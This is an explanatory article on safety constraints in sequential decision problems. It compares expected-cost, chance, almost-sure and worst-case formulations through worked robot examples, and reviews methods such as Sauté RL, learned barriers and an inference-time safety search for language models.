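# Probability-one and worst-case safety constraints in sequential decision problems, and when they cannot be met

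## Constrained decisions under uncertainty: the basic definitions

In a sequential decision problem, an agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects the situations it meets later. Examples include controlling a warehouse robot, running a power grid and scheduling drug doses. The designer usually wants the agent to perform a task well while respecting some rule. A safety constraint is the formal version of that rule. It can be weak, such as a limit on average damage, or strong, such as a requirement that damage never occur.

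The requirement that an agent "never" violate a limit commonly means either that the probability of a violation must be exactly zero or that the limit must hold under every model of the world the designer regards as possible. Random disturbances can make either requirement impossible to meet, or leave the agent so few acceptable ways to act that it does little useful work. Some designers therefore prefer to set a small, non-zero bound on the probability of a violation.

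Much of the recent work on these questions comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it is also important to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both. The definition does not specify what it means to respect a constraint when outcomes are random.

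### A robot near a stairwell

Suppose a robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. The short route runs for ten steps along the open top of a stairwell, where a painted line marks how close the robot may come. The long route goes through a corridor with no stairs. The floor by the stairwell is smooth, so at each of the ten steps a wheel has a 1% chance, independent of what happened before, of sliding over the line, and the robot then has to correct itself.

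A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for such a case. It has states (the robot's position and whether a wheel is over the line), actions (the moves it can make) and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These give the chance of each next state $s'$ and depend only on the current state $s$ and action $a$. A reward measures progress on the task. In this example, a delivery by the stairs earns 10 and one by the slower corridor earns 7. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the designer considers, here the steps in one delivery.

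A policy $\pi$ is the rule the robot uses to pick its actions. It may be deterministic or randomised. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy can also use what happened earlier. A run is one pass from the start to the horizon, and two runs under the same policy can differ because the slips are random.

For safety, the designer adds a constraint cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$. For the robot, this cost is 1 for every step with a wheel over the line and 0 otherwise. Let $C$ be the total constraint cost of a run, $d$ the threshold $C$ should not exceed, and $V$ the event that the run contains at least one violation. The designer can then impose any of four requirements.

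| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost constraint | $E_\pi[C] \le d$ | Averaged over all possible runs, the total cost is at most $d$. |
| Chance constraint | $P_\pi(V) \le \delta$ | The probability that a run contains a violation is at most $\delta$. |
| Almost-sure constraint | $P_\pi(V) = 0$ | The probability that a run contains a violation is exactly zero. |
| Worst-case constraint | $E_{\pi,M}[C] \le d$ for every $M \in U$ | The limit holds under every model $M$ in the uncertainty set $U$. |

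Suppose the designer sets $d = 0.2$ and the robot always takes the stairs. Ten steps at 1% each give an expected cost of 0.1, which is below $d$, so the policy satisfies the expected-cost constraint. The probability of at least one slip is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, so the policy satisfies a chance constraint at 10% but violates one at 5%, and it also violates the almost-sure constraint. In a thousand deliveries, roughly 96 would include a wheel over the line. The corridor policy has cost zero in every run and satisfies all of these constraints, but it earns 3 fewer units of reward per delivery.

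### Randomness in the model and ignorance of the model

The calculation used 1% as the true probability. In practice the designer has estimated it, perhaps from a few weeks of trials on a dry floor, and the true figure could be higher. The designer therefore does not know which model is right, or what will happen on the next run even if the model is right. More data reduces the first uncertainty but not the second, because a wheel can still slip by chance.

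Unlike almost-sure constraints, which concern randomness within a given model, worst-case constraints concern uncertainty about the model itself. The designer collects the plausible transition models into an uncertainty set, usually built around a best estimate called the nominal model, and requires the limit to hold for all of them. In a robust MDP, a policy is evaluated under the worst model in the set. The difficulty of finding such a policy depends heavily on the shape of the set, especially on whether it has rectangularity, the property that the worst model can be chosen independently for each state.

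A policy that satisfies a worst-case constraint on expected cost can still produce violations in individual runs. If the slip probability can be anywhere from 0.5% to 2% per step, the worst model gives an expected cost of 0.2, which equals the threshold, so the stair policy satisfies the constraint. Under that model, a wheel still crosses the line in about 18% of runs. If the range extended to 3%, the worst expected cost would be 0.3 and the policy would fail the constraint, even with the same nominal model.

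Whether a policy satisfies an almost-sure constraint depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are, so the constraint rules out the same policies whether the probability of a slip is 1% or 0.0001%. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) call an estimated model consistent if it gives positive probability to exactly the transitions that have positive probability in reality. They prove that any consistent estimate identifies the same safe actions as the true model, even if its probabilities are badly wrong. If an estimate omits one possible transition, however, a policy can satisfy the constraint in the model and violate it in reality.

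A designer can ask that any of the other requirements hold for every model in $U$. Requiring $P_{\pi,M}(V) = 0$ for every $M \in U$ guards against both kinds of uncertainty. Some authors also use "worst case" to mean the worst possible run of a single known model, which is much closer to an almost-sure requirement.

### Constrained MDPs and feasible policies

An MDP with limits of this kind is called a constrained MDP. The standard reference, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), covers a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. In the classical form, the cost and the constrained quantities are all expectations.

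A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint, and a problem is feasible if at least one policy does. If cleaners close the corridor and the robot must still deliver the medicine, its almost-sure problem has no feasible policy, but its expected-cost problem still has one.

When the objective and constraints are expectations, the problem can be written as a linear program. For any policy, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected share of time the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, known as the occupancy measure. Expected reward is the sum of $x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $x$, as are the conditions that make $x$ a possible occupancy measure (what flows into a state must flow out again). Standard software solves the linear program efficiently when the transition probabilities are known. The probability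 of at least one violation is not a sum of this kind over the original states, because a violation adds to it only if no earlier violation has occurred in the run.

Altman's theory also shows that stationary policies suffice for expected-cost constraints, provided they may randomise. For example, randomising helps the robot if the threshold is tightened to 0.05. Always taking the stairs is then infeasible and always taking the corridor earns 7, but choosing between them with a fair coin at the junction has an expected cost of exactly 0.05 and earns 8.5 on average. This policy is feasible because the constraint averages cost over safe and risky runs. An almost-sure constraint rules it out, because a policy that takes the stairs half the time still has a positive probability of a slip.

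Randomised policies are hard to defend to a hospital board. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) raises the same worry about accountability, but shows that if policies must be deterministic, even checking whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. If randomisation is allowed and there is only one constraint, the check takes polynomial time.

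Many algorithms fold the constraint into the reward by using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and maximising reward minus $\lambda$ times constraint cost. In the robot's case the correct multiplier is 30, because the stairs then score $10 - 30 \times 0.1 = 7$, the same as the corridor. But every mixture of the two routes then also scores 7, including the mixtures that break the constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* identifies this as a general flaw in the method, since knowing the correct multiplier does not by itself pick out a feasible policy.

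### Cumulative and step-by-step constraints

The constraints so far limit a total over the run. That suits battery charge or wear, where more use now can be offset by less use later. Other rules apply at each moment. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Good behaviour earlier in the run does not permit the robot to drop it. They call such constraints state-wise and require the cost of every transition to stay within its limit.

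Averages can be more misleading when the limit is cumulative, as a small example from Castellano and colleagues shows. At each step an agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If expected damage must be at most 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6. Damage then averages 5, but one run in six has none, and the chance of more than 5 units is $(5/6)^6$, about 33%. If instead total damage must stay within 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, for the same average reward. This policy requires the agent to remember how much damage it has taken, so no stationary policy on the original states can match it. The counting policy also satisfies the expected-damage constraint, but that constraint allows the random policy too, and the usual restriction to stationary policies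 then selects the random one.

When the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, the distinction disappears, because a total is zero only if every term is.

### Seven formulations and how they relate

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts the field into seven problems. All seven maximise expected reward and differ only in the constraint. In the table, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight.

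| Problem | What the constraint limits | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected total cost | $E_\pi[\sum_h \gamma^h c_h] \le d$ |
| 2 | Expected discounted count of visits to unsafe states | Problem 1 with $c_h = 1$ in unsafe states, 0 elsewhere |
| 3 | Probability of visiting any unsafe state | $P_\pi(V) \le d$ |
| 4 | Expected cost at each step, with a limit that may vary | $E_\pi[c_h] \le d_h$ for all $h$ |
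| 5 | Total cost, almost surely | $P_\pi(\sum_h \gamma^h c_h \le d) = 1$ |
| 6 | Cost at each step, almost surely, with a fixed limit | $P_\pi(c_h \le d) = 1$ for all $h$ |
| 7 | Cost at each step, almost surely, with a limit that may vary | $P_\pi(c_h \le d_h) = 1$ for all $h$ |

This list does not include requirements that must hold for every model in an uncertainty set. Wachi and colleagues treat worst-case criteria as a separate branch of safe reinforcement learning, following García and Fernández.

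The seven problems can be related in two ways. One problem is *transformable* into another if, for every constraint of the first kind, some constraint of the second kind allows exactly the same policies. One problem is a *conservative approximation* of another if every policy feasible for the first is also feasible for the second. Solving the approximation therefore never yields a policy that violates the original constraint, but it may exclude policies that satisfy it. Wachi and colleagues prove that Problems 1 and 2 can be transformed into Problem 4, and Problems 5 and 6 into Problem 7.

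These proofs rely on the remaining budget. A total stays within $d$ exactly when each step's cost stays within what the earlier steps have left over. The step limits can therefore depend on the run. If the robot is allowed at most one slip per run, almost surely, the limit at step 5 is 1 if no slip has yet occurred and 0 otherwise. Limits fixed in advance would not work, because permitting a single slip at any step requires every limit to be at least 1, which would permit ten slips. In the transformation of Problem 1, the limits also depend on the policy. The equivalence is sound if the state includes the agent's remaining budget, but it does not reduce a cumulative constraint to a fixed limit at every step.

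A conservative approximation links the chance constraint to the expected count of violations, and the proof is short. Let $I_h$ equal 1 if step $h$ is a violation and 0 if not, and let $N$ be the sum of the $I_h$, the number of violations in the run. Then

$$P_\pi(V) \;\le\; \sum_{h} P_\pi(I_h = 1) \;=\; \sum_{h} E_\pi[I_h] \;=\; E_\pi[N].$$

The inequality is Boole's. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts overlaps more than once. The first equality holds because the mean of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The second holds because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Keeping the expected number of violations below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability of any violation below 5%. The count must be undiscounted, because discounting would give a late violation less weight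 than its probability.

The approximation is more conservative when violations cluster. On the stair route, slips are independent, and the bound of 10% is close to the true 9.6%. Now suppose the floor is dry and safe on 99 deliveries in 100, and on the remaining one it is wet and the wheel stays over the line for all ten steps. The expected number of violations is again 0.1, but the probability of any violation is only 1%. A designer who enforces a 5% chance constraint by limiting the expected count to 0.05 would reject this route, although it easily satisfies the constraint.

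### Two meanings of "zero violation"

When costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the expected-cost and almost-sure constraints coincide, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this fact in *SB-TRPO*. They require the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to be zero, then restate the requirement as an expected discounted cost of zero so that standard methods apply. They note that most earlier work uses positive thresholds, such as 25 on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, and any positive threshold allows some violations. Their guarantee applies to the policy after training, and they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another contained setting.

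Other papers use the same words for a much weaker guarantee. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) constrains an expected discounted sum. Earlier algorithms met such a limit only up to a small error. The paper's algorithm uses a slightly tighter limit so that the error cannot push the expected sum past the original limit, and this is what "zero" violation means there. The per-step terms in the sum range from −1 to 1, so good steps can offset bad ones even within a single run.

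Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, likewise promise a policy with "zero violation with arbitrarily high probability", where zero violation means that the expected total cost is at most a budget $b > 0$. If the budget is 5 and each unsafe step costs 1, a policy that spends five steps of every run in an unsafe state has zero violation. The high probability is over the randomness in the training data, and is not the share of later runs that avoid unsafe states.

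Shrinking the budget $b$ does not turn this guarantee into the strong one. The number of training episodes that Liu and colleagues need grows with $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the budget. Costs cannot be negative, so $\zeta$ is at most $b$, and the required number of episodes grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero.

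## The case for constraints that hold with probability one

Supporters of almost-sure constraints object mainly to averaging. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) suggest that a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough for landing a plane. At that rate, an airport with 500 landings a day would have about five failures a day. They raise the same objection for self-driving cars, since a car can satisfy an expected-cost constraint on lane-keeping and still leave its lane in front of a lorry.

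An average safety cost can hide high-cost runs even when nothing in the environment is random. Sootla and colleagues built a simulated double pendulum in which doing the task well conflicts with keeping the safety cost low. They trained agents on it with two standard methods for expected-cost constraints: constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. The trained agents kept the safety cost low from some starting positions but put the task first from others. The average cost met the limit, but a few runs looked like those of an agent trained with no constraint.

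Almost-sure constraints matter most when different runs affect different people. Suppose a hospital robot never touches anyone on the surgical ward but bumps into a patient on every trip to the children's ward. If half its trips go to each ward, it averages half a bump per trip. This satisfies a limit of 0.5 on the average, but the safe trips to the surgical ward do nothing to protect the children. An almost-sure constraint must hold from every starting point, so it excludes this policy. The argument is weaker when a single owner bears all the costs and can pool them, as a haulage firm does with tyre wear across its lorries.

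### Safety as a yes-or-no question

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that learning which actions are safe is easier than learning which is best, because whether an action can cause damage is a yes-or-no question.

The simplest case is a set of machines, each of which causes damage with its own unknown probability $\mu_a$ whenever the agent uses it. If the designer tolerates no damage at all, the agent can drop a machine the first time it causes damage. This rule never drops a flawless machine. The agent uses a faulty one $1/\mu_a$ times on average before dropping it, so the expected number of times it uses faulty machines stays bounded however long it continues. In the usual version of the problem, where the agent looks for the machine with the highest reward, the reward it loses by using worse machines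 grows without limit.

With a tolerance above zero, a single damaging use is no longer enough to show that a machine is unsafe. The agent has to run a statistical test on each machine, and the designer has to make two choices that zero tolerance avoids. The first is how often the test may reject a good machine by mistake. A lower error rate requires more uses of the bad machines. The second is a margin just below the tolerance, inside which the test is inconclusive.

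The advantage shrinks as faults become rarer. A machine that causes damage once in a million uses will be used a million times on average before the rule eliminates it, and until then the agent cannot tell it from a flawless one.

### Learning a barrier for zero damage

An action that does no harm itself can still lead to a state from which every action does harm. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, handle this with a barrier function $B(s,a)$, which equals 0 if, after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, some policy can avoid damage with probability one from then on, and $-\infty$ otherwise. They prove that the value of any policy is its ordinary expected reward plus a barrier term of this kind. An agent can therefore learn which actions are feasible without looking at the reward, and a designer who later changes the task can reuse the barrier.

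The agent starts with $B = 0$ everywhere. After each transition from $s$ to $s'$ it observes a damage signal $d$, equal to 1 if the transition caused damage and 0 if not, and applies the update

$$B(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a').$$

If there was damage, $\log 0 = -\infty$ bars the action permanently. If there was none, $\log 1 = 0$ and the entry changes only if every action in $s'$ is already barred. Suppose a robot enters a narrow passage unharmed, but both exits have caused damage on earlier runs. The maximum over the exits is then $-\infty$, so the update also bars the move into the passage. Over many runs, the update bars earlier and earlier moves in this way, back to the last state where the robot still had a safe choice. The update can be added to an existing algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state.

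*Assured RL* also ends every run as soon as damage occurs. A run then contains at most one violation, so the expected number of violations equals the probability of a violation, and Boole's inequality from the previous section becomes an equality.

The method's weakness is that the agent initially treats every action as safe and can learn otherwise only from damage. Castellano and colleagues accept in the 2021 paper that an agent without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training, but they bound the number of these events. Safety with probability one applies to the policy the agent ends up with.

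### A budget for damage

Many rules are less strict than zero damage. A delivery robot can survive a few knocks, and its owner may only need to be sure that it never takes more than it can survive. For this case Castellano and colleagues, in the paper on almost-sure constraints that the previous section introduced, let the designer set a damage budget $\Delta$ and require

$$P_\pi\Big(\sum_t D_t \le \Delta\Big) = 1,$$

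where $D_t$ is 1 if step $t$ causes damage and 0 otherwise.

In the left/right example from the previous section, where each left move brings one unit of reward and one of damage, this constraint rules out almost every policy without memory. A policy that looks only at the current state and goes left with probability $p$ makes $\Delta+1$ left moves in a row with probability $p^{\Delta+1}$. For $p = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 5$, this probability is one in a trillion, but it is still above zero, so the policy is infeasible. The only feasible policy without memory always goes right and earns nothing, while an agent that can count its left moves goes left five times.

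To keep total damage within $\Delta$, a policy needs to remember only the remaining budget. Castellano and colleagues add this number, $K_t$, to the state. It starts at $\Delta$ and falls by one with each unit of damage, so the enlarged model has $\Delta+1$ copies of every original state, one for each value of $K$ from $\Delta$ down to 0. A new damage signal fires only if damage arrives when $K$ is already 0. Total damage stays within $\Delta$ exactly when this signal never fires, which reduces the problem to the zero-damage case. At a limit of zero, the almost-sure and expected-cost constraints coincide, so Altman's theory applies, and policies that depend only on the enlarged state are enough.

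Which actions may the agent take with a given remaining budget? Let $k_*(s,a)$ be the smallest budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of never overspending. Castellano and colleagues prove that it satisfies

$$k_*(s,a) \;=\; \max_{s'\,:\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big[\,\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the move from $s$ to $s'$ can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The maximum runs over every next state that is possible, and the minimum reflects the agent's freedom to choose its best action once it gets there. A policy on the enlarged state is feasible if and only if it never picks an action whose $k_*(s,a)$ exceeds the remaining budget.

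The only thing that matters about each probability in this formula is whether it is positive, so a consistent model, in the sense of the previous section, is enough to find $k_*$. Rare transitions take more samples to detect.

### The recursion by hand

In this example, a robot has to get from a pharmacy to a ward, and damage now means a knock to its casing. The three states are the pharmacy, a landing halfway, and the ward, where the run ends.

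At the pharmacy, the robot can take a ramp or a lift. The ramp brings it to the ward unharmed 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it slides, is knocked once and ends up on the landing. The lift always brings it to the ward, but the doors always knock it once. From the landing, the robot can go on to the ward, with a 30% chance of a knock, or go back to the pharmacy, which always results in a knock.

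The algorithm sets every budget to zero and then applies the right-hand side of the recursion repeatedly until the budgets stop changing. The ward needs no budget, so its value stays at 0.

| Round | Pharmacy: ramp | Pharmacy: lift | Landing: go on | Landing: go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In round 1 every action has a value of 1, because each can cause one knock and the algorithm does not yet account for later knocks. In round 2 the ramp rises to 2, because the slide causes one knock and the landing needs a budget of at least 1 according to the round 1 values. Going back also rises to 2, because the robot takes one knock on the way and then needs at least 1 at the pharmacy. Round 3 gives the same values as round 2, so these are the minimal budgets.

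The starting point matters because the recursion has many solutions. Adding 1 to every entry of a solution, including the ward's, gives another solution, and an algorithm that started there would stay there and return budgets that are too large. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting from zero leads to $k_*$, the smallest solution. In some other models, an agent cannot rule out an endless series of knocks, so the numbers grow forever and no finite budget is enough.

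With a budget of 2, the robot may use either route. If it slides off the ramp, it arrives on the landing with 1 left and must go on, since going back needs 2. With a budget of 1, it must take the lift, and with a budget of 0, no policy is feasible.

With a budget of 1, disregarding probabilities can also lead to many more knocks on average. A robot that takes the ramp, and goes on if it slides, averages $0.01 \times 1.3 = 0.013$ knocks per delivery and takes two knocks in 0.3% of deliveries. The lift causes exactly one knock every time. Under the almost-sure constraint, the robot therefore takes about 77 times as many knocks on average to remove a 0.3% chance of a second knock. This is reasonable if the first knock leaves only a scratch and a second would wreck the robot, but it makes little sense if the second is no worse than the first.

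### What the left/right experiment adds

Castellano and colleagues simulated the left/right example with $\Delta = 5$ and several expected budgets $c$. For each budget, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$. The damage under that policy varied widely from run to run, and at $c = 5$ about a third of runs exceed 5 units of damage.

A designer could try to fix this by tightening the bound on the average. To keep the share of runs above 5 units at 1%, $c/(1+c)$ must be the sixth root of 0.01, about 0.46, so $c$ has to fall from 5 to about 0.87. The average reward equals $c$, so it also falls to about 0.87, while the counting policy earns 5 and never exceeds 5 units.

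In a second version, a left move causes damage only 60% of the time. The counting policy moves left until it has used up its budget, so it always earns at least 5 and averages about 8.3. The memoryless policy for $c = 5$ has the same average but earns less than 5 in about 43% of runs. Here the almost-sure constraint makes the reward steadier without lowering its average.

The comparison makes the almost-sure constraint look somewhat better than it is, because only the agent under that constraint can count. Much of the difference comes from this memory. The constraint itself helps because a designer who imposes it cannot overlook the need for memory, since almost no policy without memory satisfies it.

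### Sauté RL: the budget as a safety state

The recursion needs a list of states and possible transitions, which a designer does not have for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") keeps the idea of a remaining budget and leaves the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning. The costs can be any nonnegative numbers, and their discounted sum must stay within a budget $d$. Sootla and colleagues add a safety state $z$ that follows

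$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma = 1$, as in all the experiments with the method, $z$ is what remains of the budget. When $\gamma < 1$, later costs weigh less, so unspent budget covers more of them, and the division accounts for this. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent cannot recover, and the constraint on the total therefore holds exactly when $z_t \ge 0$ at every step.

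The constraint then becomes part of the objective. Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. The agent incurs the ordinary task cost while $z \ge 0$, and a penalty $n$ at every step once $z$ is negative.

If $n$ is infinite, the resulting problem enforces the almost-sure constraint without stating it separately. A policy with any positive probability of overspending has an infinite expected cost, so a policy with a finite expected cost overspends with probability zero. The best policy with a finite expected cost is therefore also the best almost surely safe policy. The theorem assumes that a policy with finite cost exists.

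Training cannot use an infinite penalty, so in practice $n$ is a large finite number. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal cost rises towards its value for infinite $n$ as $n$ grows. They add that in some settings the policy for a large $n$ may still be a poor approximation.

Under a finite penalty, risking a violation can still maximize expected reward if the violation is rare enough. In the previous section's stairwell example, the robot's short route earns 3 more per delivery and has a 9.6% chance of a violation. A penalty applied once per run deters the robot from the stairs if it exceeds $3/0.096$, or about 31. If the chance of a slip were one in a million per step, the penalty would have to exceed 300,000. The almost-sure constraint forbids the stairs in both cases, but no single finite penalty does so for every slip probability.

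Large penalties also caused problems in training. On the double pendulum, where the task cost lies between 0 and 1, raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but more outliers appeared at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute these outliers to numerical problems and note that the differences were not large. Still, preventing the rarest violations requires the largest penalties, which are the hardest to train with.

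### Benchmark results and later work

The benchmark results date from 2022 and come from simulated control tasks, including one in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright within a safety budget of 30. Sootla and colleagues made Sauté versions of three general-purpose algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC), trained each with five random seeds, and ran each trained policy 100 times. No run of a Sauté policy went over budget, but some runs of CPO and the Lagrangian versions did. The paper describes the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs would also usually stay within budget for 500 runs.

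The Safety Gym benchmark was harder. A simulated robot has to get past hazards to reach a goal, and its state consists of dozens of sensor readings. A few runs of the Sauté policy broke the constraint. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO did the task better on average but broke the constraint regularly. A limit on the average of only the worst runs, known as conditional value at risk, came closer to the Sauté results on Safety Gym but failed on a robot-arm task.

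When Sootla and colleagues removed the safety state $z$ on the double pendulum but kept the penalty, the agent could no longer observe how much of its budget remained. It left much of the budget unused and did the task worse. They also trained an agent with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. The resulting policy worked for different budgets without retraining, since changing the budget only changes the starting value of $z$.

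Sauté RL does not address violations during training, so the same group worked on them next. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start training with a stricter safety budget than the designer wants and gradually relax it, because they had noticed that low budgets produced smaller bursts of safety cost early on. One version adjusts the budget with a standard feedback controller and another with Q-learning. They aim to reduce violations, and consider it nearly impossible for an agent without a model to avoid them completely.

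The same paper argues that expected-cost constraints often need the safety state too. In its example, two routes cross inside a hazardous area, and each stays within the cost limit. An agent that reaches the crossing by one route and leaves by the other exceeds the limit, so it needs to know how much cost it has already accumulated to choose correctly. This supports the view that the gains over older methods come as much from memory as from the choice of constraint. More recently, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applied state augmentation to constrained problems with no final step.

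### Almost-sure safety for language models

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the safety state to text generation. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds the next token, a word or piece of a word. The transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from how the language model samples tokens. A separate model, trained beforehand to score harmfulness, assigns a safety cost as the answer grows, and the safety state tracks how much remains of a budget of 10.

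InferenceGuard leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among the model's possible answers. In the main setting, it samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each and continues from the best quarter. A continuation that has used up the budget receives a large penalty. A second network, the critic, uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget and how useful it will be. If no continuation passes, the system samples again and avoids the tokens that the failed batch had at the same positions.

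Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for judging the safety of answers. They used two models, Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does. The table compares InferenceGuard with three alternatives: the model alone, a method that samples several hundred answers and picks one using a Lagrange multiplier on safety cost, and ARGS, a token-by-token search guided here by the cost model.

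| Model and method | Answers within budget | Average reward | Average cost | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best of 500 with multiplier | 54.0% | 5.51 | −1.44 | 145 |
| Alpaca, ARGS with cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | −2.21 | 78 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 71 |
| Beaver, no search | 75.9% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 1.2 |
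| Beaver, best of 200 with multiplier | 85.8% | 6.61 | −3.62 | 58 |
| Beaver, ARGS with cost model | 98.4% | 0.01 | −3.27 | 90 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 39 |

On both models, the multiplier method has a lower average cost than InferenceGuard but goes over budget more often, which illustrates the complaint about averages. ARGS with the cost model stays within budget fairly often, but its answers are short, often garbled and nearly worthless by the reward model's score.

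InferenceGuard's 91% on Alpaca is a large improvement, but about one answer in eleven still went over budget, which is far from almost sure. The paper's theorem, which extends the one for Sauté RL, covers the optimal policy for an infinite penalty, and the search only approximates that policy. If the second batch of continuations also fails, the system continues with it and returns the best answer it has at the end, even if that answer is over budget. The paper also explains "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is looser than exactly one.

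The experiment also doesn't match the theorem, whose proof assumes that safety costs are never negative. Most of the average costs in the table are negative. If the running total can fall, harmless text later in an answer can restore budget that harmful text has already used.

Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the cost model's score stays within 10. The same kind of learned cost model guides the search, supplies the critic's training targets and is used to label answers as safe in the results, so a harmful answer that it scores as harmless counts as a success. Searching through 128 candidates at a time may also make such errors more common among the final answers, because the search favours answers that the cost model scores well. The experiment has no independent judge of harm, so the 100% on Beaver measures agreement with the cost model. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks,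 which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, to future work.

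## The case for planning against the worst model

Errors in a model's probabilities do not affect whether a policy meets an almost-sure constraint, as long as the model is right about which transitions are possible. They can, however, lead a planner to choose a policy that violates an expected-cost or chance constraint. For example, the robot's stair route meets a chance constraint that limits the probability of a slip to 10% per run if the probability of a slip is 1% per step. If the true figure is 1.2%, the probability of a slip during a run is 11.4%, and the route violates the constraint.

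Choosing the policy with the best estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot can take any of 20 routes, each with a true slip probability of 1% per step, and the designer has watched 100 steps on each. A given route shows no slips with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so about seven of the 20 will have an estimated slip probability of zero. An optimiser that treats these estimates as exact will pick one of those seven, and the robot will slip more often than the designer expects.

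A simulator can also leave something out. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a small grid where every move goes where the agent intends, then tested them on a slippery version. An algorithm that planned only for the training grid learned the shortest path to the target, which can break the safety limit when moves slip. An algorithm that planned for a set of models around the training grid learned a longer, safer path.

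The case for worst-case planning rests on one line of mathematics. Let $U$ be the uncertainty set, $M^*$ the true model and $\pi$ a policy that satisfies the worst-case constraint. If $M^*$ belongs to $U$, then

$$E_{\pi,M^*}[C] \;\le\; \max_{M \in U} E_{\pi,M}[C] \;\le\; d.$$

The first inequality holds because a maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member, and the second is the constraint itself. The designer does not have to know which model in $U$ is true or how likely each one is. If $M^*$ lies outside $U$, the first inequality can fail, so the guarantee no longer holds. A larger set is more likely to contain $M^*$, but it generally lowers the reward the agent can secure and leaves fewer feasible policies.

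For each state and action, the set usually contains every distribution over next states within a chosen distance of the nominal one. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists total variation, $\chi^2$ and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as popular choices of distance. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the nominal probability of slipping is 1% and the chosen total variation distance is 0.005, the set includes slip probabilities from 0.5% to 1.5%.

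The choice of distance affects which modeling mistakes the set covers. The KL divergence of a distribution $p$ from the nominal one is infinite if $p$ allows a transition that the nominal model rules out. If the designer's data contain no slips and the nominal model gives them probability zero, a KL set of any finite radius excludes every model with slips, whereas a total-variation set includes some of them.

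### Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust MDP, the designer looks for the policy with the best guaranteed reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{M \in U}\; E_{\pi,M}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

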